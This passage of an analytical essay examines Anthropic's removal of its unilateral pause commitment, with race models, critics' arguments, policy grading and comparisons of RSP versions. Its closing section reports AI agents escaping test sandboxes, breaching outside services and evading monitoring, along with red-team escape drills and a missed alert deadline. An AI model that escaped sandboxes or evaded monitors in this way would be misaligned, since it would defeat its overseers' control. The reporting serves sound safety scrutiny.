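A developer can therefore pause quite safely for about as long as its lead lasts. This fits the first of Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments, which requires a delay only when the company is clearly ahead. The table doesn't account for the fact that pausing uses up the lead, which the developer might need later for a more dangerous model.

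The pause also affects risk after it ends. Suppose it gives the developer time to finish safeguards that halve its risk from 2% to 1%. Even if 60% of the work moved to the rival during the pause and made overall risk a percentage point higher, the safeguards would make up for this within six months of resuming, provided all the work came back. This benefit counts only if the pause lets staff finish the safeguards sooner than they otherwise would have.

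Some of the work may also never return to the developer. If 30% stays with the rival permanently, each later six months carries a risk of 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5%, or 2.2%. That is slightly higher than the 2% risk without the pause or the safeguards, even though the developer has halved its own risk. The pause and safeguards together increase this later risk whenever more than 25% of the work is lost permanently. This calculation expresses premise 3 in numbers, but it leaves out any safety research that would have helped other developers.

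The long pauses that Karnofsky feared look worst. With no lead and 60% of the work moving elsewhere, a three-year pause would add six points of risk before any reduction from the new safeguards, compared with half a point for a three-month pause.

### Marginal risk as a justification

The developer's marginal risk is *a* − *d* × *b*, which was half a point for Alder in the earlier example. A developer that justifies going ahead on these grounds is making a claim about *a*, *d* and *b*.

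The developer can estimate its own risk only roughly. Its rival's risk is harder to estimate, and Karnofsky concedes that it is very hard to know the state of competitors' safeguards, or even what their unreleased models can do. The share that would move is mostly guesswork until somebody pauses. Modest errors in the risk estimates change the answer a lot. If the developer's risk is really 3% and its rival's 4%, the break-even share rises from 40% to 75%.

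Going ahead can also raise the developer's own risk. The developer is more careful than its rivals because of its safeguards, but it considers pausing only when the safeguards for its new model are not ready. If going ahead without them raises its risk to 4%, compared with a rival's 5%, the break-even share is 80%, and a pause would probably reduce risk.

### What a race model adds

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a formal model of a race in which several teams try to be first to create a powerful AI. The model starts from the following assumptions:

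- Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which they call enmity, measures how much the team minds losing.

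A high *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning, instead of letting a rival win, is worth *s* × *e* to the team. However, it was already going to win 1 time in *n*, and each of those wins is now more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

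*s* = *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*)

If this is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster would be 50%. With five teams, it would be 80%.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 2, the chance of disaster comes out as follows:

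| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding more teams usually does too. Information about rivals' progress also increases the danger, because a team that knows its rival is close has more reason to cut corners. Publishing how capable one's models are may therefore add to the danger, though Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

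In the model, a team that drops out leaves a smaller and usually safer race. With *μ* and *e* at 1 and no information, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 75%. This seems to count against Anthropic's argument, but the model assumes that all the teams have the same values and follow the same strategy. It includes no especially careful developer, so it can't be used to estimate what the world would lose if one left.

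The paper does not consider a team that publicly commits to complete safety, but a small extension of its model covers that case, which is closer to the dispute. With two teams, no information, and *μ* and *e* both at 1, the other team's best reply is to raise its safety level from 0.5 to about 0.82, because it no longer has to cut corners to win. The committed team still wins a third of the time, the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, and both teams are better off by their own standards.

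This works only if the rival fears a disaster too. If the rival doesn't believe in the danger and takes no precautions whatever the other team does, a completely safe team never wins and disaster is certain. The careful team does best by lowering its safety level to a third, which gives it a 22% chance of winning and reduces the chance of disaster to 93%. Racing helps in this case, as Anthropic argues, but only slightly.

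In the model, a unilateral promise can make a race much safer or let the most careless team win, depending on how the rival responds. Karnofsky's claim that some companies would welcome a pause as an opportunity implies that at least some rivals are unresponsive. The model is little help in estimating how large these effects would be in reality, because it has one winner and one moment of danger, and no team can pause for three months and then carry on.

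### Was it ever a promise?

The argument against pausing alone may be sound, but Anthropic had told people for more than two years that it would pause. Habryka wrote in a comment on Karnofsky's post that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. The phrase refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens when he later wanted to.

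Habryka argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He imagined a website that tells a worried user it has committed never to send private messages to third parties. A week later, it changes its privacy policy under a clause that allows this, then sends the messages. The user would not be satisfied to hear that the original statement accurately described the policy at the time.

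Those he criticised included Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the first policy. Hubinger replied that the policy did state the conditions for a pause, and that he had been addressing only that question, not whether Anthropic might change the conditions. He also pointed out that he had always tied the value of these policies to regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely.

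His 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right* supports him on regulation. Under his plan, companies would commit to stop scaling at certain capability levels until they met safety targets, and governments would then make the commitments compulsory. He thought governments were good at dealing with a reckless minority once most companies had agreed to a standard. He preferred this plan to campaigning for an immediate pause because it included a condition for resuming. In a later comment, one reader wished the essay had said directly that voluntary policies alone were unlikely to make companies pause until they were reasonably safe.

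Hubinger also observed that companies give up future value more easily than present value, so it is easier to get commitments about models they have not built yet. This helps explain why Anthropic was willing to make the promise in 2023. It is also a reason to expect trouble later, because the value will be in the present when the company has to keep the promise. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* noticed this early, calling Anthropic's policy "basically an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

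Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had always included a warning that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself irrevocably, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. But his claim that the warning was always there is too strong. Williams and Freund note that the first version had only the narrow exception for extreme emergencies, and that Anthropic added the broader escape clause in the second version, a year later.

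According to PC Gamer, Anthropic originally wrote in 2023 that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fell behind. The word "implicitly" fits Karnofsky's description of the commitment as implied, but his critics can point to the word "requires".

The policy changed Anthropic's behaviour when meeting its standard was difficult but possible. Karnofsky credits it with protections against jailbreaks that he thinks Anthropic would not otherwise have built, because they needed sustained work from many teams with other priorities. Changing the policy also took him about a year of effort. But Anthropic did change the commitment when meeting it would have required a long pause.

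### The people who relied on it

Habryka gives an example of people acting on the promise. He often met people who thought it vital that American companies beat China to powerful AI. When he told them that China would steal the model weights, some answered that this couldn't be right, because Anthropic had committed to resisting such theft. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if the company had been more open about how hard that was.

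Others had never counted on the promise. Commenters on thezvi's post about trust discuss a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy at all.

Karnofsky wants people to judge the revision on its merits, without presuming that any loosening is dishonourable. He warns that if companies expect to be condemned whenever they loosen a policy, they will make fewer and weaker commitments, and he says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy had he foreseen this reaction. The warning is fair, but if companies can drop commitments without criticism, outsiders have no reason to rely on them. Judging whether the new policy is better also doesn't settle what Anthropic owed to people who had planned around the old one.

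### Could a pause create the political will?

Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously, because it would have meant giving up revenue, and that it might have prompted governments to act. They doubt that a Risk Report would have the same effect if it found the risk unacceptably high and then justified going ahead.

Karnofsky expects the opposite in the current climate. Anthropic would have to pause when it could no longer show that the risk was low, which might be long before it could convince anyone that the risk was high. He thinks Anthropic would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that a developer that falls behind may have less influence on negotiations. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in the future, and has a private document describing when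 one might be right. But he does not trust himself to write those conditions into a binding rule.

In the break-even model, the political effect could determine whether a pause is worthwhile. Suppose again that 60% of the work moves and the pause adds one point of risk. The pause is still worthwhile if it has a more than 20% chance of bringing about regulation that would cut total risk by five points. If the public dismisses it as a false alarm and later warnings lose force, the pause adds more than one point of risk.

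Participants in the LessWrong discussion also disagree about how much political support there was for regulation. Habryka points to SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some harms, and to calls in Congress for a halt to data centre construction. He argues that people concerned about AI risk should have pressed for such measures directly instead of spending so much effort on conditional commitments. Another participant replies that they had seen almost no political support for slowing AI down and rather more for rules based on testing. Neither can show what would have happened if Anthropic had paused.

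### The same argument in every developer's hands

Any developer can claim that if it paused, a more reckless one would take its place, but this cannot be true of every developer. Suppose there are two, Alder and Birch. A pause by Alder alone would raise the risk while it lasted only if some work moved to Birch and Birch were more dangerous. In that case, Birch could not correctly make the same claim about Alder. In a larger group, the claim is always wrong when the most dangerous developer makes it. Each developer may still sincerely believe that it is the careful one.

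A weaker claim, that pausing alone would hardly lower the risk, can be true for everyone at once. It can be true for both Alder and Birch even though the total risk stays at 5% if both continue. Marginal risk is therefore a reasonable way to predict the effect of a lone decision, but a poor standard for a whole industry.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic gives up little by dropping the promise. He does not believe any frontier company will significantly slow down on its own because of a policy like this, and thinks a company that made the promise for show would drop it as soon as it mattered. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' actual reports and plans, and that this will push rivals to match the good ones. Williams and Freund are less sure, because several companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

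### Commercial interest

The argument also favours what Anthropic would want to do anyway, since continuing to train and sell models helps it keep its revenue and investors. Karnofsky works there and also has the family connection he disclosed in 2024. He acknowledges the trade-off, writing that a company that gave business needs almost no weight against safety would not stay competitive, and that other developers would not copy its practices.

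Anthropic's argument may be right even though the company has an interest in it. Williams and Freund, who work for a separate research organisation, were initially rather negative about the change but came to agree with most of Anthropic's reasoning. They see three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, partly because the escape clause would tempt the company to understate its marginal risk. Anthropic could also have kept a promise to pause for at most a few months at every threshold. The break-even model suggests that such pauses would be much less likely to backfire than a pause lasting years.

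A company's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the argument's estimates than to doubt its logic. A company under pressure to declare its models below a threshold is also under pressure to conclude that its rivals are careless and that all its customers would leave if it paused. Karnofsky's account of how strong that pressure was is a reason to have someone outside the company check those estimates.

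### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is about facts, and someone who changed their mind about those facts should also change their mind about whether pausing alone is wise. Once a developer has paused, outsiders can roughly measure how much work moves to rivals by tracking customers, hiring and investment. They can estimate lead times by comparing released models, though unreleased ones may be further ahead. The political effect is harder to isolate because governments respond to many things at once, but a real pause would still provide better evidence than the forecasts people had in February 2026.

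The dispute about the promise would remain. Someone could accept every factual claim Karnofsky makes and still think Anthropic broke its word. Someone else could think a pause would have lowered the risk, but that Anthropic never promised one because its policy had an amendment procedure. They disagree about whether reserving the right to change a commitment cancels it, and about how much a company owes people whom its staff encouraged to rely on it.

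People often excuse a broken promise if circumstances have changed unforeseeably. Anthropic's announcement comes close to this excuse by citing a political climate that had turned against regulation. Karnofsky's account weakens the excuse. He writes that the politics were not a recent discovery and that he mainly wanted to correct design flaws. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, a year before Anthropic told the public. If the promise was a mistake from the start, the people relying on it had a stronger claim to be told earlier.

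## How to judge whether the new policy is adequate

The new policy's adequacy is a separate question from whether Anthropic broke its word by changing its policy in February 2026. Judging adequacy requires comparing what the old and new policies oblige Anthropic to do. Several outside groups grade frontier safety policies, but none designed its grading system to measure a change like this one.

### How outsiders grade the policies

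Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria:

- **Credibility.** If the company followed the policy, how likely is it that the risk would stay acceptable?
- **Robustness.** Does the policy allow for uncertainty?
- **Feasibility.** How hard is it to meet the commitments?
- **Compliance.** How likely is the company to meet them?
- **Empowerment.** Do the people who carry out the policy have the power to do so?
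- **Transparency.** Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them?
- **External scrutiny.** Do third parties examine the policy?

The paper breaks its criteria down into 21 indicators. For the credibility criterion, for example, graders look for a clear causal account of how the company's thresholds, tests and safeguards would keep the risk low. They grade each criterion from A to F, partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues suggest doing the grading through surveys of independent researchers, audits by people with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which graders discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their grades. The paper contains only sample grades and does not score any real company.

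Alaga and colleagues acknowledge that many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, and that they did not weight them even though some probably matter more than others. The weights matter here because a stricter policy is often harder to follow. For example, a strict policy might keep the risk acceptable 90% of the time if the company followed it, but the company might be only 20% likely to do so. A modest policy might work only 40% of the time if followed, but the company might be 90% likely to follow it. If neither policy does any good when ignored, the strict one works 18% of the time and the modest one 36%. If the company were 50% likely to follow the strict policy, it would work 45% of the time and be the better of the two. Two graders could therefore agree about the text of versions 2.2 and 3.4 and still disagree about which is better, because they disagree about whether Anthropic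 would ever have paused.

The non-profit SaferAI scored twelve existing policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs its own decisions. Each of these four areas counts equally. The researchers scored every criterion from 0 to 100%, giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two of them made the initial scores and two others reviewed the results.

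Anthropic scored highest, with 34% for version 2.2 of its policy, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues set a deliberately high standard, so low scores partly reflect how young the field is. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the policy of G42, which came third.

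These scores measure whether a policy contains the right kinds of commitment, not whether the commitments are good or the company keeps them. A company can score well for having thresholds even if it has set them too high to identify a dangerous model. On whether companies keep their commitments, Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a model card although its policy promised to share test results.

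The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than the policies. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In its July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. One area is the safety framework itself, which the panel graded using indicators borrowed from SaferAI. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the grades reflect the February rewrite but not version 3.4.

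The panel gave Anthropic a B- for its framework and a C+ overall, the highest grade in both cases. Reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose, and the Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much they disagreed. The Institute also cannot verify what companies claim about themselves. On one indicator, companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which is closer to a political position than a safety practice.

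In its comparison of common elements, METR quotes the relevant passages so that readers can judge the wording themselves, and it gives no scores. The December 2025 edition covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy.

Five companies appear in both sets of grades.

| Developer | SaferAI score for the framework, 2025 | Future of Life Institute grade for the framework, 2026 | Future of Life Institute overall grade, 2026 |
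|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The grades are less exact than they look. The Institute's text gives OpenAI an overall grade of C+, but its table lists the same score as a C. SaferAI ranked Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the Institute's panel ranked Meta lower, both overall and on its framework alone. Stelling and colleagues credited Meta for spelling out its threat scenarios and marked Google DeepMind down for discretionary wording.

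An overall grade can also hide the withdrawal of a pause commitment. Anthropic received a C+ in both the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, although it withdrew its commitment in between. The framework makes up only a sixth of the overall score, so a zero for it would have lowered Anthropic's score from 2.66 to about 2.2, still above Google DeepMind's 2.01.

### Seven tests for this change

Some of the graders' criteria apply directly to the February rewrite. SaferAI looks for measurable triggers with fixed responses. The rubric covers who has power inside the company and who can check its work from outside. The Institute's panel worried most about whether commitments last and whether they depend on competitors. These criteria suggest seven tests, and the table shows how the two versions do on each. The trigger test uses the threshold for dramatically faster AI research, because the other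 tests depend most on that threshold.

| Test | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 | Which is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precise is the trigger? | Appendix C: roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute in a year | Section 1: models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress | 2.2 is more precise |
| What response does it require? | Sections 2 and 6.2: have stronger safeguards first; for ASL-3, also withdraw the model, delete its weights or pause training if necessary | Section 1 and Appendix A: carry out the company's own plans, and delay only in two competitive situations | 2.2 |
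| Who decides? | Sections 3.3 and 4.3: two executives, who inform the board and the Trust before going ahead | Section 3.4: the same two, who inform the board and the Trust after approving a Risk Report, or need their approval if marginal risk plays a major part | Mixed |
| Who can check? | Section 7.2: the public sees summaries, and outsiders review procedure yearly | Sections 3.5, 3.6 and 4: the public sees redacted Risk Reports, outside experts review some of them, and the yearly review continues | 3.4 |
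| How easily can Anthropic amend it? | Section 7.1: the board approves after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic publishes the change before it takes effect | Section 4: the same, but Anthropic may publish on the day | 2.2, slightly |
| How far does it depend on rivals? | Footnote 17: Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is reckless | Appendix A: Anthropic must delay only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful | 2.2 |
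| Can outsiders tell whether it kept past promises? | Section 7.2: Anthropic periodically publishes information on possible violations | Section 3.3: each Risk Report covers missed goals and noteworthy changes in safeguards | 3.4 |

Counting the rows would be a poor way to choose between the versions, because if a policy required no response, even perfect disclosure would make up for that only if someone else responded.

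### The trigger and the response

Under version 2.2, roughly 1,000-fold growth in effective compute within a year crossed the upper AI research threshold, whatever had caused it.

Version 3.4 compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose progress without that help had already risen to 50-fold a year. Doubling the rate would then mean 50 × 50, or 2,500-fold growth in a year. A year of 1,500-fold growth would cross the old threshold but fall short of the doubling the new one requires. The new threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

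The new definition is closer to the danger, which is AI speeding up its own development. A boom in chip production could have crossed the old threshold without help from AI. But the new definition depends on a rate of progress that nobody can observe once AI is doing much of the research. Anthropic also explains that the doubling test would not count cases where AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

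The threshold for novel weapons became more precise, but the one for known weapons became less precise. For known weapons, version 2.2 compared what a funded attacker could achieve in up to a year with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. Version 3.4 keeps the threshold but omits that comparison.

A precise trigger is most useful when crossing it requires a burdensome response, because the company then has the most reason to interpret the trigger in its own favour. Version 3.4 has a less precise AI research trigger, but crossing it often requires less of Anthropic. By Karnofsky's argument, this should make the company more candid, and in November 2026 Anthropic did declare that the automated R&D threshold had been met. The drawback is that this declaration no longer leads to a pause by default.

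One way to test a rule that depends on rivals is to imagine that every developer adopts it. Suppose five developers have models past the automated R&D threshold, and none has adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, all five would have to stop, and the escape clause would apply only if one of them went ahead recklessly. Under version 3.4, none would have to delay, because none would have a clear lead or be able to show that its competitors were safe.

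The newer rule does better once four of the five companies have strong safeguards and the fifth can see that they do, because the fifth must then delay until it matches them. The rule can help maintain a high standard across the industry, but it doesn't require any company to act first unless one is clearly ahead.

### Who decides and who can check

The same two executives make the main decisions under both versions. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised that if the executives decided to deploy a model, they would share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Trust "before moving forward". Version 3.4 ties this step to Risk Reports, which can come after a release, so the policy no longer guarantees that the board and the Trust see the full case before every deployment. In exchange, both bodies gained their veto over reports that rely heavily on marginal risk.

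Staff have better ways to report violations. Under version 2.2, they reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. Anthropic now gives them a choice of recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and it updates the board every quarter. But outsiders may learn less about these reports. Anthropic used to promise to publish information on them periodically, but now says only that it "may" notify the public of a proven violation that poses a material safety risk.

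Disclosure about the models themselves has improved considerably. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to publish summaries of its tests and safeguards when it deployed a model, but to share details of models it kept for internal use only with a US government agency. Risk Reports now cover the more dangerous internal models too. Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version, and acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if rivals' models make its marginal risk small.

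Outside reviewers may also publish criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review, as long as they protect confidential information. METR has reviewed the August 2026 report. But Anthropic calls external review an experiment, and it is compulsory in only a few circumstances.

### When disclosure can replace a pause

A pause can reduce risk even if nobody outside the company is paying attention, but a Risk Report does so only if it changes what somebody does. That person has to receive the report in time, understand it despite the redactions, conclude that the risk is too high, and have the power to act. If each of these four conditions had an even chance of being met, the report would lead to action about one time in sixteen.

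People inside Anthropic can act fastest. Employees who see the unredacted report can object, refuse to work on a model or resign. The board and the Trust also see it, but they have formal power to block only in the marginal-risk case. Customers can leave, but this makes the world safer only if they don't switch to something more dangerous.

Outside reviewers understand the evidence better than most readers but cannot stop a release. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, by which time people may have been using the models for months. It hopes reviewers will eventually finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. That would help because the people with power could then read the criticism before they decide.

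Governments have the most power. Anthropic dropped its promise to notify the US government about more dangerous models, but Williams and Freund note that Risk Reports appear broadly consistent with what developers must already give regulators in California and the European Union. Some officials therefore probably receive similar evidence directly.

A government can also interrupt a model's release quickly, whether or not the developer has promised to pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, using an export-control directive and citing national security. This case does not show that a worrying Risk Report would lead to the same result.

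To be an adequate replacement, disclosure has to work at least as often as Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. The more confident someone was that Anthropic would pause, the more they have lost. Someone who expected it to use the escape clause or amend the policy has lost little, and may consider even a small chance of outside action an improvement.

### Verdicts on version 3

Williams and Freund belong mainly to the second group. Writing in a personal capacity on GovAI's site, they say they already thought a pause was unlikely. They think Risk Reports help compensate for the lost promise, because no other frontier developer explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also value the coverage of internal models, which can be dangerous before release.

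Williams and Freund's main remaining objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it will be "grading its own homework". Anthropic argued that there were no established organisations to do the reviewing. They reply that a commitment to work with such organisations would give people a reason to set them up. They also propose fairly undemanding promises that would not depend on what rivals do, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the Roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability. They think Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only collective action can solve the problem.

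These proposals are persuasive because they are compatible with Anthropic's main argument. The fear of falling behind careless rivals is little reason to avoid a board vote, even if it may be a reason not to promise a long pause. Williams and Freund conclude that whether the change is good overall depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

The Future of Life Institute's panel was harsher. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel objected that several companies now say they need not apply their standards strictly if competitors don't, which encourages all of them to lower their standards together. The Institute recommends that Anthropic reverse the change to its pause commitments and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones based on risk.

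The concern about shared incentives is strong, as the example of the five developers shows. The evidence that Anthropic caused the wider retreat is weaker. The Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pause pledges. But OpenAI had added its provision about rivals ten months before version 3.0. A year before version 3.0, Google DeepMind had made its adoption of safeguards partly conditional on what other developers did. Anthropic seems to have joined this trend rather than started it, though its example may make it harder to reverse.

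thezvi, who had criticised the broken promises, also assessed version 3.0 separately as a new policy. He expects it to have some influence on Anthropic's decisions, but sees flexibility as its fundamental design principle. If he is right, reading the policy closely will reveal less about what Anthropic will do than watching what it does.

### The Roadmap's record

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is the earliest evidence of how Anthropic treats its goals. Its clearest success is the red-teaming goal, which the company reported completing on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence that it would meet this goal, which suggests it had not chosen an easy target.

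Other goals have been harder to assess. On 8 July, Anthropic said that publishing its Advanced AI Framework had met its goal of producing a roadmap for policymakers, and that it planned to set a new policy goal. Two days later, it clarified the wording of a goal about upholding Claude's constitution, the public document that describes how the model should behave. A clarification can make a goal easier to meet, so readers need to compare the old and new wording.

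The security goals are more revealing. Anthropic changed its priorities among them because, it said, progress on a different goal would improve safety more. It also reported that initial discussions had left it sceptical about isolated networks, which it no longer considered feasible within the next one to two years, a period in which it said powerful AI might arrive. It still planned to complete the first phase of the work.

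This candour is useful, and a company should stop pursuing a security project that will not work. But it also shows how the Roadmap differs from a pause commitment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop or use the escape clause if it lacked the required security, whereas if it falls behind on a Roadmap goal, it has to explain itself but may carry on. The policy discourages weakening a goal only because Anthropic could not achieve it, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has done so.

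Outsiders could learn more from this record by separating goals that Anthropic met as originally written from goals it reworded, replaced or missed. They could also check whether it meets goals about as often as it expected to. If it achieved nearly all the goals it had rated as moderately likely, it may be setting them too low. A handful of goals over eight months is too few to check this, and one success in red-teaming is weak evidence that Anthropic will meet its hardest security goals.

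### What the law requires

Three sets of rules impose minimum requirements on these voluntary policies. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

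New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to write and publish a safety framework. Williams and Freund count it among the laws that built on the companies' own policies.

Companies can sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. When they update it, they must record how and why it changed. The code's test of acceptable risk comes closer to a pause commitment than anything in SB 53.

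None of these rules prevented Anthropic from withdrawing its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic also meets its legal obligations mainly through other documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025, and uses the RSP for the safety measures it considers most important. Breaking a promise in the RSP may therefore have different legal consequences from breaking one in the framework.

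Fines for breaking a promise could discourage companies from making precise ones. A regulator can easily prove that a company broke a promise to stop training until an auditor had approved its security, but would struggle to prove that it had failed to take "appropriate measures". A cautious lawyer would therefore prefer the second wording. Stelling and colleagues accept that detailed commitments may expose companies to liability, but argue that the policies are supposed to provide this kind of accountability.

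The evidence so far is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Anthropic, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, so the law does not seem to have made them write less. But it also found that these frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers, the details that would make violations easiest to prove. Stelling and colleagues judged version 2.2 of the RSP more comprehensive than Anthropic's compliance framework. That could be because companies are more cautious in documents written for regulators, or because the RSP had broader aims.

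Fear of fines probably does not explain the February rewrite on its own. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, months before California passed SB 53, and a $1 million fine is small for a company of Anthropic's size. Higher penalties could give companies more reason to promise less. Legislators could reduce that incentive by writing some of the thresholds and responses into law, where they would apply whatever a company promised.

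## July to October 2026: what made developers pause

Anthropic and OpenAI did not have to stop work when they activated stronger safeguards in 2025 and early 2026, because they had the safeguards ready. Between July and October 2026, both companies stopped some work. Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause unilaterally, and OpenAI's policy called for halting development only at the Critical level. These months therefore provide some evidence about whether developers stop without such a promise, and why.

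### OpenAI's August pauses

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and of four other services. OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided job by job what could resume.

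A broader pause followed, in which OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and earns a score for success. OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended and gave no start date. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

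OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stressed the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. However, no tripwire gave warning of the breach. Astra took no part in it, and OpenAI had not classed any earlier model as Critical.

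OpenAI had foreseen this kind of failure in its April 2025 framework. Under the High level for hacking, it warned that models able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. The framework required safeguards against misaligned models for large-scale internal deployment, but a test run is arguably not a deployment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in The Next Web article *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

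### Anthropic's halt

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's position on 19 August was that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic posted that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The halt to evaluations may already have been under way on 19 August, so the two statements do not necessarily show that Anthropic changed its mind.

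In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, according to the Anadolu Agency. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so it did not require the halt.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically. Staff shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. In August, OpenAI had said that for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that category, the company missed the deadline by about two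 hours.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other internal use of its most capable models where the work involved tools. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. Some reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used. It concluded that agents had no trivially easy route to the internet that would also hide their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes or routes the monitors would detect.

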